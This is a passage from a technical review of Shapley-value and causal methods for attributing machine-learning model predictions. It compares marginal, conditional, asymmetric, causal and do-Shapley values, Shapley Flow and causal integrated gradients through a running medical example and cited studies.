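This conclusion applies only to the model because the argument separates the model's inputs from the real features. Without that separation, setting $X_1$ to 1 would mean changing the patient's exposure, which would change the disease and then the symptom score, so the missing feature would not keep its overall distribution. Because of the separation, we can make the argument without knowing what causes what in the world, but we also can't learn this from its conclusion.

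Janzing and colleagues illustrate conditional averaging with a model that ignores one of its inputs. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. For the case (1, 1), the marginal Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. The conditional values are 0.25 each, because learning $X_2$ reveals $X_1$ and so changes the expected output. $X_2$ therefore gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. Shapley's formula assigns zero to any player that adds nothing to the value function, but under conditional averaging $X_2$ does add something to it.

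They also ran experiments on linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this benchmark than conditional ones, both with simulated Gaussian features and on 10,299 records of smartphone motion data. But in a linear model this benchmark equals the marginal Shapley value (0.5 × 1 and 0.5 × 2 in the example above), so conditional values could hardly have come closer, and the case for marginal averaging rests on the four premises.

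### Objections to both versions

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice of distribution a "catch-22" because each option has a serious defect.

Conditional values can credit features that the model never uses, both in the example with two identical features and in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they scored body mass index along with the other features, conditional values gave it credit and the other features' shares shrank.

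This may be useful when a lender drops a protected attribute from its model but keeps a close proxy, because conditional values could reveal that the predictions still track the attribute. Chen and colleagues see this as a possible use, but note that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies.

However, an unused feature can receive credit whether or not it influences the outcome. In the running example, suppose a model uses only the symptom score and predicts $\tfrac23 X_2$. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$, the conditional values are 1/3 for the unused exposure and 1 for the symptom score. For a model that uses only exposure and predicts $X_1$, they are 2/3 for exposure and 1/3 for the unused symptom score. The unused feature gets 1/3 under both models, although exposure causes the disease and the symptom score does not.

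Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature. If the running example contained a copy of the symptom score, the conditional value of exposure would fall from 7/12 to 4/9, and the symptom score and its copy would get 19/36 each, even though the predictions and the information in the data would be the same. Two auditors checking the same model for discrimination could therefore reach different figures only because one of them listed a redundant feature.

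The main defect of marginal averaging is that it creates inputs that never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with features $X_1$, $X_2$ and their product $X_3 = X_1X_2$. Holding $X_1$ and $X_2$ fixed while drawing $X_3$ from its overall distribution almost always gives an input where $X_3 \neq X_1X_2$. The model was not trained on any such input, so its output there is little evidence of what it has learned, but that output is still used to compute the explanation.

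The copied symptom score shows how much this can matter. Call the copy $X_2'$. The functions

$$0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5X_1 + 5.5X_2 - 5X_2'$$

give the same prediction for every real case, because $X_2$ and $X_2'$ are always equal. In the case above, the marginal values for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_2'$ are 0.5, 1 and 0 for the function on the left, and 0.5, 11 and −10 for the one on the right. Conditional values are the same for both functions, since they depend only on the model's output for inputs that occur.

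Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, replies that these problems are practical ones, caused by sparse data or models that extrapolate badly, and that an analyst can often fix them at least in part. By contrast, he considers the conditional approach wrong in principle. His argument seems right for someone checking how software responds to arbitrary inputs, because the values of 11 and −10 correctly describe the function. It is less convincing for an audit. Kumar and colleagues cite other researchers who built models that discriminate on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that the SHAP software generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

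Conditional averaging avoids impossible inputs only if the analyst can estimate the distribution of the missing features given each subset of known ones, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. *RelShap* (2026) lists the common shortcuts, such as assuming that the features are jointly Gaussian. A poor estimate can bring back the unrealistic inputs the method is meant to avoid.

### Choosing by purpose

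Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the analyst's goal. They recommend marginal values for explanations that are "true to the model" and conditional values for those that are "true to the data", and they support each recommendation with an experiment.

They fitted a logistic regression to records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their population means. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, which sometimes ranked features that the model barely used near the top.

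The result was close to guaranteed, because replacing a feature with its mean in a logistic regression changes the log odds by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value on that scale. The experiment also tracked only the predicted risk. A real applicant cannot change one entry on the form and keep the rest of their finances fixed. A better score also need not make them more likely to repay, just as cough drops got visitors into the hypothetical hospital while they were still infectious.

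Shapley values can mislead even when used as advice on how to change a model's decision. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with a single feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with $x = 1$, whose output is 2, gets a Shapley value of 2. They might conclude that increasing $x$ further would help, but 2 is already the maximum output. With only one feature, the marginal and conditional Shapley values are identical, so this problem does not come from how the method fills in missing features.

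Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only some members of a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because a gene that the Lasso dropped can still get a nonzero conditional value if it is correlated with a gene the Lasso kept.

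Replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features, worked about as well as switching to conditional values. When the team ranked genes by marginal values, the Elastic Net recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

The gene experiment does not show that conditional values find causes. It was designed so that every gene that mattered was a cause of the response, no gene was an effect of it, and nothing unmeasured influenced both the genes and the response. In that setting, spreading credit among correlated genes helps to recover causes that the model dropped. If the features include an effect of the response, such as the symptom score, conditional values credit it too. "True to the data" therefore means true to the associations in the data, which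 are only part of the data-generating process.

### The dispute since 2024

Rozenfeld tried to settle the dispute by showing that conditional Shapley values contain hidden causal assumptions. In the running example, these values average two ways of dividing the 1.5. If exposure ($X_1$) is added first, it gets 1 and the symptom score ($X_2$) gets 0.5. If the symptom score is added first, it gets 4/3 and exposure gets 1/6. Some methods that use a causal graph would choose the first division if $X_1$ influenced $X_2$, and the second if $X_2$ influenced $X_1$. Because conditional Shapley values average the two, Rozenfeld concludes that they treat a correlation as causation in both directions.

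This is a good reason not to read conditional values causally. It is a weak objection to using them to measure how much each feature reveals about the prediction, because that use involves no causal claim. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats the conditional version as the relevant one when the question is which features carry information about the prediction, rather than what happens when someone intervenes on them.

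*Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models”* (Zhao, 2024), a talk to the Royal Statistical Society, shows that a causal question can remain even when the two versions agree. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the model output $X_2$. Both versions give $X_1$ a value of zero. But suppose $X_2$ was generated by multiplying $X_1$ by another random sign. Then changing $X_1$ in the world would always flip $X_2$, and therefore the model's output. We can't tell whether this is so from the model and the joint distribution of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

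Practice is still divided between conditional and marginal averaging. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and sets the marginal one aside. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version for tree-based models, use marginal averaging by default. It also notes that two software packages that can compute conditional values do not provide confidence intervals with proven coverage for them. Convenience also affects the choice. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) uses marginal averaging and mentions that conditional averaging would require estimating high-dimensional conditional distributions.

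Users may prefer the version with the least realistic inputs. *Joint-marginal* averaging draws each missing feature separately, which breaks its links with both the other missing features and the known ones. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports a study in which analysts gave this version the highest ratings for clarity. The ratings are evidence of what people find easy to read, but readers can find an explanation clear even when it addresses a different question from theirs.

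In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should report their value function along with their results. The mathematics does not seem to support a stronger conclusion. Janzing and colleagues' argument settles which version describes the effect of changing a model's inputs, but not whether that is the effect an analyst cares about.

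### From the model to the outcome: partial dependence

Marginal averaging can sometimes reveal a causal effect on the real outcome. The height of a *partial dependence plot* at $x_1$, the model's average output with the feature set to that value, is $E[f(x_1, X_2)]$. This is the marginal value function with only $X_1$ known. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this formula is the same as one that Judea Pearl derived in 1993 for computing causal effects from observational data, the *back-door adjustment*. For a feature $X_j$ and the other features $X_C$, it is

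$$E[Y \mid do(X_j = x)] = E_{X_C}\bigl[\,E[Y \mid X_j = x, X_C]\,\bigr]$$

If the model $f$ equals the inner expectation, the right-hand side is the partial dependence of $f$ on $X_j$. The plot then shows the causal effect on $Y$ under three conditions:

- The model is close to $E[Y \mid X]$, the true mean of the outcome given the features.
- None of the other features is a descendant of $X_j$.
- The other features block every *back-door path*, meaning every path between $X_j$ and $Y$ that has an arrow pointing into $X_j$. Such paths typically arise from common causes.

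If the other features block all back-door paths, any association between $X_j$ and $Y$ among cases with the same values of those features is due to the effect of $X_j$. The formula then averages over these groups of cases, weighting each by its share of the whole population. This is correct only if setting $X_j$ would not move cases from one group to another, which is why the other features must not be descendants of $X_j$.

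The data must also contain cases with the relevant values of $X_j$ in every group. Otherwise the model has to extrapolate. Zhao connects this requirement to the problem of unrealistic inputs. But for the model's own output, we don't need to check for hidden common causes, because $\hat Y$ depends only on the inputs.

Zhao and Hastie apply the idea to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that air pollution influences none of the other features, such as crime and the age of the houses, and that these features block all back-door paths. Under these assumptions, the plots suggest that pollution has little effect on prices until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or whether the two share a cause that is missing from the data.

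The condition about descendants fails for distance to the city's employment centres, since location can affect crime and other features of an area. In the raw data, prices rise with distance, but the model's predictions fall with distance when the other features stay fixed. Zhao and Hastie interpret the rise as the total effect of distance, including its effects through features such as crime, and the fall as its direct effect. On this interpretation, buyers would pay more for a central house if the area were otherwise the same.

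In the running example, partial dependence gives the wrong effect for both features. The plot for exposure is $0.5x_1 + 0.5E[X_2] = 0.5x_1$, a line with slope 0.5, while the true effect is 1. The plot is wrong because $X_2$ is a descendant of $X_1$. More exposure would raise the symptom score, but the plot keeps the score at its overall distribution as exposure changes. The model itself is exactly $E[Y \mid X]$, and there are no back-door paths to block because no arrow points into $X_1$. The direct effect of exposure is also 1, because the symptom score is not a step between exposure and disease, so the plot does not show a direct effect as it does in the Boston example.

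The plot for the symptom score also has a slope of 0.5, although the true effect is 0. Here $X_1$ is not a descendant of $X_2$, but the arrow from $Y$ into $X_2$ is itself a back-door path, and no other feature can block it.

Removing the symptom score from the model would correct the plot for exposure. The best predictor from exposure alone is $X_1$, whose plot has the correct slope of 1, but it has twice the squared error. Choosing features for accuracy can therefore make a plot misleading about causal effects, and an analyst will notice this only if they know which features are downstream of the plotted one.

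Identifying whether a feature is a direct cause of the outcome may require less knowledge than estimating the size of its effect. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies the average change in a model's output when a feature switches from 0 to 1 and all other inputs stay fixed. This change is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of $Y$ if the model reproduces $P(Y \mid X)$ precisely, faithfulness holds, there are no unmeasured variables, and no feature is a descendant of $Y$. An analyst then needs to know only which features come after the outcome, not how the features influence one another. Faithfulness excludes cases like the two coins in the exclusive-or example, where the average change is zero.

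The condition on unmeasured variables is the hardest to meet. In the reading-glasses example, a good stroke model without data on age would use the glasses, so changing that input would change the output. Cheng and colleagues accept such a feature as a stand-in for the hidden cause. This may be reasonable for a domain expert judging whether a model makes sense, but not for someone looking for a way to prevent strokes. Hidden causes can also make a suppressor look like a direct cause. The researchers propose removing suppressors by checking which features are independent of the outcome, but this test can miss other false positives.

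## Attributing a model's output along a causal graph

In the running example, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, more exposure raises the symptom score, but changing the symptom score does not alter past exposure. Neither averaging rule from the previous section captures this direction, because marginal averaging passes no change between the features and conditional averaging passes changes both ways. The methods below use a causal graph to pass changes only from causes to their effects.

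These methods still explain the model's output $f(x)$, so their graph covers only the features. In the example, exposure $X_1$ affects the symptom score $X_2$ through the disease $Y$. Since $Y$ is not an input, the graph is $X_1 \to X_2$. The predictor is the same as before, $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$, and so is the case, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. The output for this case is 1.5, and the average output is 0.

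### Asymmetric Shapley values

Shapley's formula gives equal weight to every order in which the features can join. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow unequal weights:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the possible orders, and the weights $w(\pi)$ sum to 1. The analyst builds in causal knowledge by giving equal weight to the orders in which every known cause comes before its effects, and zero weight to the others. $v$ is the conditional value function.

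In the running example, the only remaining order puts exposure before the symptom score. Learning that $X_1 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and then learning that $X_2 = 2$ raises it to 1.5. The asymmetric values are therefore 1 and 0.5, compared with 7/12 and 11/12 when both orders count. The symptom score gets credit only for what exposure did not predict. The actual score is one point above the 1 expected at this exposure, and the model gives each point a weight of 0.5.

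The analyst needs to know at least part of the features' causal order, but not how strongly they influence one another. For example, if age is the only known cause of the other features, the method adds age first and the rest in every possible order.

Frye and colleagues tried this on US census data with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, so it carries much of their information when it is added before them.

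The method can also place effects before their causes. The team simulated university admissions in which 62% of men and 38% of women were admitted, only because women applied more often to the competitive department. With department placed before gender, the value for gender was zero. In a second simulation, men also received more referrals, which the data did not include, and the value for gender was not zero.

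Because the value function is conditional, these numbers measure information gained in a chosen order. In one experiment, a network had to detect whether a seizure was under way from one-second brain recordings, each with 178 time steps. When the steps were ordered by time, the asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25. The running total of the values closely matched the accuracy of separate networks trained on only the steps up to that point. The early steps received larger values because they came first and the later steps added little information. They did not matter more to the seizure, since most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds and each recording began at an arbitrary moment.

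### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function instead of the orders:

$$v(T) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T)\bigr]$$

The previous section used the same notation for setting a model's inputs. Here it means intervening on the real features, so whatever they affect also changes before the model produces its output.

| Features known or set | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
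|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1 = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2 = 2$ | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Setting exposure to 1 raises the expected symptom score to 1, so the expected output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as with conditional averaging. Setting the symptom score to 2 leaves exposure at its mean of 0, so the expected output is 0 + 1 = 1, as with marginal averaging. Both orders count equally:

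$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1.5 - 1) = 0.75, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1.5 - 1) = 0.75$$

Each contribution splits into a *direct effect* and an *indirect effect* on the prediction. Suppose the features in $T$ are already set and feature $i$ joins, and let $R$ be the features still unset. The direct effect changes $X_i$ in the model's input but leaves the distribution of $X_R$ as it was:

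$$\text{direct} = E\bigl[f(x_T, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_T)\bigr] - E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(x_T)\bigr]$$

The indirect effect is the further change when the features in $R$ respond to the new value of $X_i$:

$$\text{indirect} = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(x_T, x_i)\bigr] - E\bigl[f(x_T, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_T)\bigr]$$

If exposure joins first, it has a direct effect of 0.5 and an indirect effect of 0.5 through the symptom score. If it joins second, the symptom score is already fixed, so only the direct effect of 0.5 remains. Averaged over the two orders, exposure's attribution of 0.75 is 0.5 direct and 0.25 indirect. The symptom score's 0.75 is all direct because it influences no other feature.

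Two models from the previous section show how using a graph changes what is attributed to unused features. One predicts $\tfrac23X_2$ and does not use exposure, and the other predicts $X_1$ and does not use the symptom score. Conditional values assigned 1/3 to the unused feature in both models.

| Method | Model $\tfrac23X_2$: exposure, symptom score | Model $X_1$: exposure, symptom score |
|---|---|---|
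| Marginal | 0, 4/3 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional | 1/3, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Causal | 1/3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Asymmetric | 2/3, 2/3 | 1, 0 |

When attribution follows a causal graph, exposure gets credit even if the model uses only the symptom score, because changing exposure would change the symptom score and therefore the prediction. If the model uses only exposure, the symptom score gets no credit. For the model that uses only the symptom score, causal Shapley values give exposure half of its indirect effect, because they average over both orders of fixing the two features, and exposure has no effect once the symptom score is fixed. Asymmetric Shapley values give exposure the whole effect.

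The two methods also differ when features share a hidden cause. Suppose a model predicts stroke from blood pressure, and the data also record whether people wear reading glasses, but not their age. Wearing glasses helps predict blood pressure because both are associated with age, so asymmetric values give it some credit. Giving people glasses would not change their blood pressure, so causal values give it no credit, provided the analyst specifies that the dependence comes from a hidden common cause.

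### Partly known graphs

Computing $E[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T)]$ exactly requires a full causal model, and even with a complete causal graph it is not always identifiable (computable from the available data). Heskes and colleagues therefore use *chain graphs*, which order groups of features but leave the order within each group open. The analyst states whether the features in each group depend on one another because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other.

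To estimate the value of a set $T$, a program goes through the groups in causal order. It draws each feature outside $T$ from its distribution given the earlier groups. In a group whose features influence each other, it also conditions on the members of that group that are already set. It then runs the model on the completed case and averages the outputs over many draws. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes both asymmetric and causal values. The user specifies the order of the groups and, for causal values, the type of dependence within each.

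When all features are in one group, causal values equal marginal ones if the features are correlated through a hidden common cause, and conditional ones if they influence each other. An analyst who doesn't know the features' causal order therefore still has to choose between marginal and conditional averaging, but the choice now depends on where the correlations come from.

The procedure treats all dependence between groups as the effect of the earlier group on the later one, so it needs causal sufficiency (no hidden common causes) between groups. The outcome can break this condition because it is not among the features. If a model predicts a disease that causes both fever and a cough, the disease is a hidden common cause of the two symptoms, so they belong in one group marked as confounded.

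Heskes and colleagues applied the method to bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using a tree-based model with seven features and placing season before weather in the causal order. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Both days were about 13 °C, which is low for October and high for December. Marginal values were nearly the same for both days and gave most of the credit to temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of it to season, and causal values divided it between season and temperature.

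There is no correct answer to check these explanations against. The team prefers causal values partly because of psychological theories about how people judge causes, and says user studies should test how well these values meet practitioners' needs. It accepts that asymmetric orders may suit events with a clear sequence in time.

A stronger argument against asymmetric values is that they can change even when the process that generates the data does not. Suppose a model computes the exclusive-or of two fair coins and outputs 1. This is 1/2 above the average output, and each coin gets a value of 1/4. If the analyst then adds an arrow of strength zero from the first coin to the second, the first coin must enter the calculation first. It leaves the expected output at 1/2, so it gets nothing and the second coin gets the full 1/2. Causal values stay at 1/4 each.

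### Credit on arrows: Shapley Flow

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) points out that causal values have a similar weakness, because a feature can lose credit simply when the graph includes more of its effects. Suppose each feature in a chain is an exact copy of the one before and the model uses only the last. Setting any of the features then produces the full change in output, so causal values divide the credit equally. With two features the original cause gets half, and with four it gets a quarter, although its influence is the same. Asymmetric values give all the credit to the first feature, and marginal values give it all to the last.

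Shapley Flow avoids the division by giving credit to arrows instead of features. It compares the case being explained with a *background* case, such as a typical patient. An effect is computed from a cause's background value until the arrow between them is switched on, and then from the cause's value in the case being explained.

The algorithm starts at the features without parents and follows one path of arrows at a time to the model's output. Whenever the output changes, the algorithm credits the change to every arrow on the path. It follows every path downstream of one arrow before starting on the next, and averages the results over the possible orders of the arrows leaving each feature.

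In the running example, the symptom score is exposure plus a noise term $E$, which combines $N_Y$ and $N_2$. In this case $E = 1$, and all background values are 0. Opening $X_1 \to f$ adds 0.5 to the output. Opening $X_1 \to X_2$ raises the symptom score to 1, which adds another 0.5 through $X_2 \to f$. Opening $E \to X_2$ raises the score to 2 and adds the last 0.5.

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
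| $X_1 \to f$ | 0.5 |
| $X_1 \to X_2$ | 0.5 |
| $E \to X_2$ | 0.5 |
| $X_2 \to f$ | 1 |

The arrows that enter the model carry 0.5 and 1, which are the marginal Shapley values. The arrows that leave $X_1$ carry 1 in total and the arrow that leaves $E$ carries 0.5, which are the asymmetric values. Both sets describe the same flow, measured at different points. A cause that acts only through another feature has zero on its arrow to the model and its full indirect effect on its arrow to that feature. Exposure and the symptom score each send out 1, but these totals do not add up to the output because both include the 0.5 that passes from exposure to the symptom score.

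Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a survival model and health records from 9,932 people. One person was 40 years old, and the background case was 35. Age had a conditional value of −0.26, as if being older protected this person, but a marginal value of 0.10 and an asymmetric value of 0.16. The person also had low serum magnesium, which in these data suggests someone older than 40. In orders where magnesium came first, adding the true age therefore lowered the predicted risk. A graph with an arrow from age to magnesium rules out those orders.

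In tests with linear models, Shapley Flow computed both direct and indirect effects without error, while marginal values were exact only for direct effects. The team computed the correct effects from the same graphs they gave the algorithm, so these tests check that the algorithm works as intended.

Shapley Flow requires more from the analyst than the earlier methods. It needs a complete causal graph and, for every feature that has parents, a fitted function and a noise term for the variation the parents don't explain. Wang and colleagues based the graph for the health records on their own limited knowledge and call it an oversimplification.

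### Causal integrated gradients

Shapley-based methods become slow with many features. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, start from integrated gradients, which is cheaper. It adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature, multiplied by the feature's change, as the input moves from a baseline to the actual case. The causal version divides each feature's movement into a part that its parents explain and a remainder:

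$$x_i = c_i(\text{parents of } x_i) + h_i(\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case, $c_i$ predicts the feature from its parents, and $h_i$ is the remainder. The credit of feature $i$ is

$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;+\; \sum_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

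where $j$ runs over the features that $i$ directly causes. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect.

With a baseline of zero, the path in the running example is $x_1 = \alpha$, $x_2 = 2\alpha$. Exposure predicts a symptom score of $\alpha$, so the remainder is also $\alpha$. Exposure has a direct effect of 0.5 × 1 and an indirect effect of 0.5 × 1 × 1, for a total of 1. The symptom score gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for its remainder. These values equal the asymmetric ones. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method concentrates credit on root causes and may undervalue the steps in between.

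This formula follows indirect effects across only one arrow between features. If $A$ causes $B$, $B$ causes $C$ and the model uses only $C$, then $A$ gets no credit, and $B$ also gets credit for the part of its effect that came from $A$. An extended formula corrects this for longer chains, and the team's software follows effects across two arrows.

The method assumes additivity in two places. The equation for $x_i$ assumes that noise is added to the parents' effect, which fails if, for example, the noise multiplies that effect. The model the team uses to estimate $c_i$ also assumes that each parent contributes separately, so it would miss a gene that becomes active only when two regulators are present together. A more flexible model can fix this second problem, but it can't correct for hidden common causes, which distort the estimated effects.

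In simulations with 100 to 1,000 features, the team ranked features by credit and compared the ranking with the true effects of interventions on the model's output. The two agreed almost perfectly for features without parents. Causal Shapley values did almost as well but took hours instead of minutes. Both methods used the simulation's true mechanisms, so the test leaves out the difficulty of estimating them.

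The team also simulated gene activity in developing cells and trained a network to predict how far each cell had developed. A set of *transcription factors*, proteins that switch genes on and off, drove the simulation. Causal integrated gradients ranked the genes for these proteins higher than the comparison methods did. It had an advantage because it was given the regulatory network behind the simulation, while the other methods had no causal graph. The team argues that the graph alone does not explain the result, because the method's scores also tracked the transition each cell was going through.

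A harder test used real blood cells, some of which researchers had stimulated with interferon-β, an immune signal. A neural network used data on 6,941 genes to predict whether each cell had been stimulated. The true causal graph is unknown, so the team took one from a database of published gene interactions and checked the rankings against regulators inferred by a separate method. Causal integrated gradients ranked the regulators that respond to interferon higher than two standard methods did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large. The standard methods were better at finding the genes whose activity changed most. One would expect this difference if the method moves credit upstream, but the inferred regulators only approximate the true ones.

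### What happens to Shapley's axioms

Asymmetric Shapley values give up only one of the four properties that uniquely determine Shapley's formula, the requirement that interchangeable players receive equal shares. Frye and colleagues drop it deliberately, because when one feature fully determines another, an analyst may want to credit the cause. Shapley's formula must give the two features equal credit because they carry the same information.

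Rozenfeld writes that methods using a causal graph capture indirect effects at the expense of this symmetry. This is true of asymmetric Shapley values, but causal Shapley values in their standard form keep all four properties because they average over all feature orders and use the graph only in the value function.

Causal values give exposure a credit of 1/3 in the model that ignores it. As with conditional values, this does not break the rule that a player who adds nothing gets zero, because setting exposure changes the value function. Michiels and colleagues define the rule differently, as zero credit for any feature the model does not use, and say that their method breaks it by design. Asymmetric and causal values also break the rule under that definition.

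Shapley Flow applies its axioms to the arrows of the causal graph. For every cut that separates the root causes from the model, the credits of the arrows in the cut must add up to the change in output, and an arrow must have the same credit in every cut that includes it. Wang and colleagues prove that only one assignment meets these conditions, satisfies linearity and gives zero credit to arrows that change nothing. The credits from causal integrated gradients always add up to the change in output in theory, but were off by about 0.2% in the simulations. The method guarantees equal credit only to features that have the same parents, the same children and interchangeable mechanisms.

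### Why the symptom score keeps its credit

In the running example, all of these methods give the symptom score a nonzero attribution, although it has no effect on the disease. This is correct because the methods attribute the model's output, and the model uses the symptom score. A drug that changed the score without affecting the disease would still change the prediction, which is why $E[f(X) \mid do(X_2 = 2)]$ is 1 even though $E[Y \mid do(X_2 = 2)]$ is 0.

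Setting exposure ($X_1$) to 1 raises both the expected prediction and the expected outcome by 1. The two effects agree for any feature that shares no causes with the outcome and is not an effect of the outcome or of other features, provided the model equals the true mean $E[Y \mid X]$. Intervening on such a feature is equivalent to observing it, and the model's average prediction among cases with $X_1 = 1$ equals their average outcome. The asymmetric value of 1 for exposure is therefore also its effect on the disease, but the symptom score's 0.5 cannot be read in the same way.

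A more accurate graph of the features would not help. Consider a different process with the same feature graph, $X_1 \to X_2$:

$$X_1 = M_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + M_2, \qquad Y = 0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2 + M_Y$$

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variances 1, 2 and 0.5. All variances and covariances match the running example, so the data and the best predictor are the same, and every method in this section gives the same numbers. But here $X_2$ is a cause of $Y$, and setting it to 2 raises both the expected outcome and the prediction by 1. Causal values of 0.75 and 0.75 would correctly divide the effect on the outcome in this process, while in the running example they divide only the effect on the prediction. The methods cannot distinguish the two processes because their graph does not include the outcome.

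As in the running example, the outcome in the interferon experiment is upstream of features that the model uses. The researchers decided which cells to stimulate, and the stimulation changed gene expression. Activating a highly ranked transcription factor might lead the network to classify a cell as stimulated, but the cell would still not have received any interferon. The ranking may well identify genes that pass the response on to other genes, but it cannot identify causes of the outcome that the network predicts, because no gene in the data causes that outcome.

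## Attributing the outcome itself to its causes

Explaining what made a patient ill, rather than what drives a model's prediction, requires including the outcome $Y$ in both the causal graph and the value function. The graph of the running example is then $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ again, which differs from the graph in which the symptom score causes the disease.

### do-Shapley values

Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed *do-Shapley values* in 2022. These keep Shapley's formula and take the value of a set of features to be the expected outcome when someone sets those features to their values in the case at hand:

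$$v(T) = E\bigl[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)\bigr]$$

The only change from causal Shapley values is that $Y$ replaces the model's output $f(X)$. The names are easy to confuse, and Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, treat them as synonyms. The results can differ a good deal. In the running example, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, setting exposure to 1 raises the expected severity of the disease from 0 to 1, and setting the symptom score does nothing, whether or not exposure is already set:

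$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$$

Each feature had a causal Shapley value of 0.75 in the same case. The symptom score has a do-Shapley value of zero because it is not an ancestor of the outcome, and this holds for any such feature.

Do-Shapley values also handle the exclusive-or example, because the value function allows interventions on several features at once. Suppose the two coins show 0 and 1, so that $Y = 1$. Setting either coin alone leaves the expected outcome at 1/2, and setting both raises it to 1, so each coin gets half of the increase, or 1/4. Both coins were irrelevant under the definition of causal relevance that considers one feature at a time.

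The value function averages over the whole population, even when the features come from one patient. An exposure of 1 gives an expected severity of 1, but this patient's severity also depends on the noise term $N_Y$. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) shows how to account for the difference between actual and expected severity when the noise is added to the effect of the direct causes and $Y$ shares no hidden cause with the features. The method adds the noise to the game as an extra player, whose share is the actual outcome minus the outcome expected from the direct causes. If the patient's severity is 1.8, exposure gets 1, the symptom score gets 0 and the noise gets 0.8. The 0.8 shows how much of the severity the recorded causes leave unexplained, but not what was responsible for it.

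### Which effects the data can supply

Nobody can observe $E[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)]$ directly in records where no one intervened. Parafita and colleagues use the example of a salary that depends on age, education and seniority, where age also affects education, and education affects seniority. The back-door adjustment gives the effect of education:

$$E[Y \mid do(\text{education} = e)] = E_{\text{age}}\bigl[E[Y \mid e, \text{age}]\bigr]$$

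The right-hand side contains only quantities that ordinary data can supply, so the effect is identifiable.

Hidden common causes can make this impossible. Witter and colleagues give two processes in which a hidden variable $U$ determines $X$:

$$X = U, \quad Y = X - U + E \qquad\qquad X = U, \quad Y = E$$

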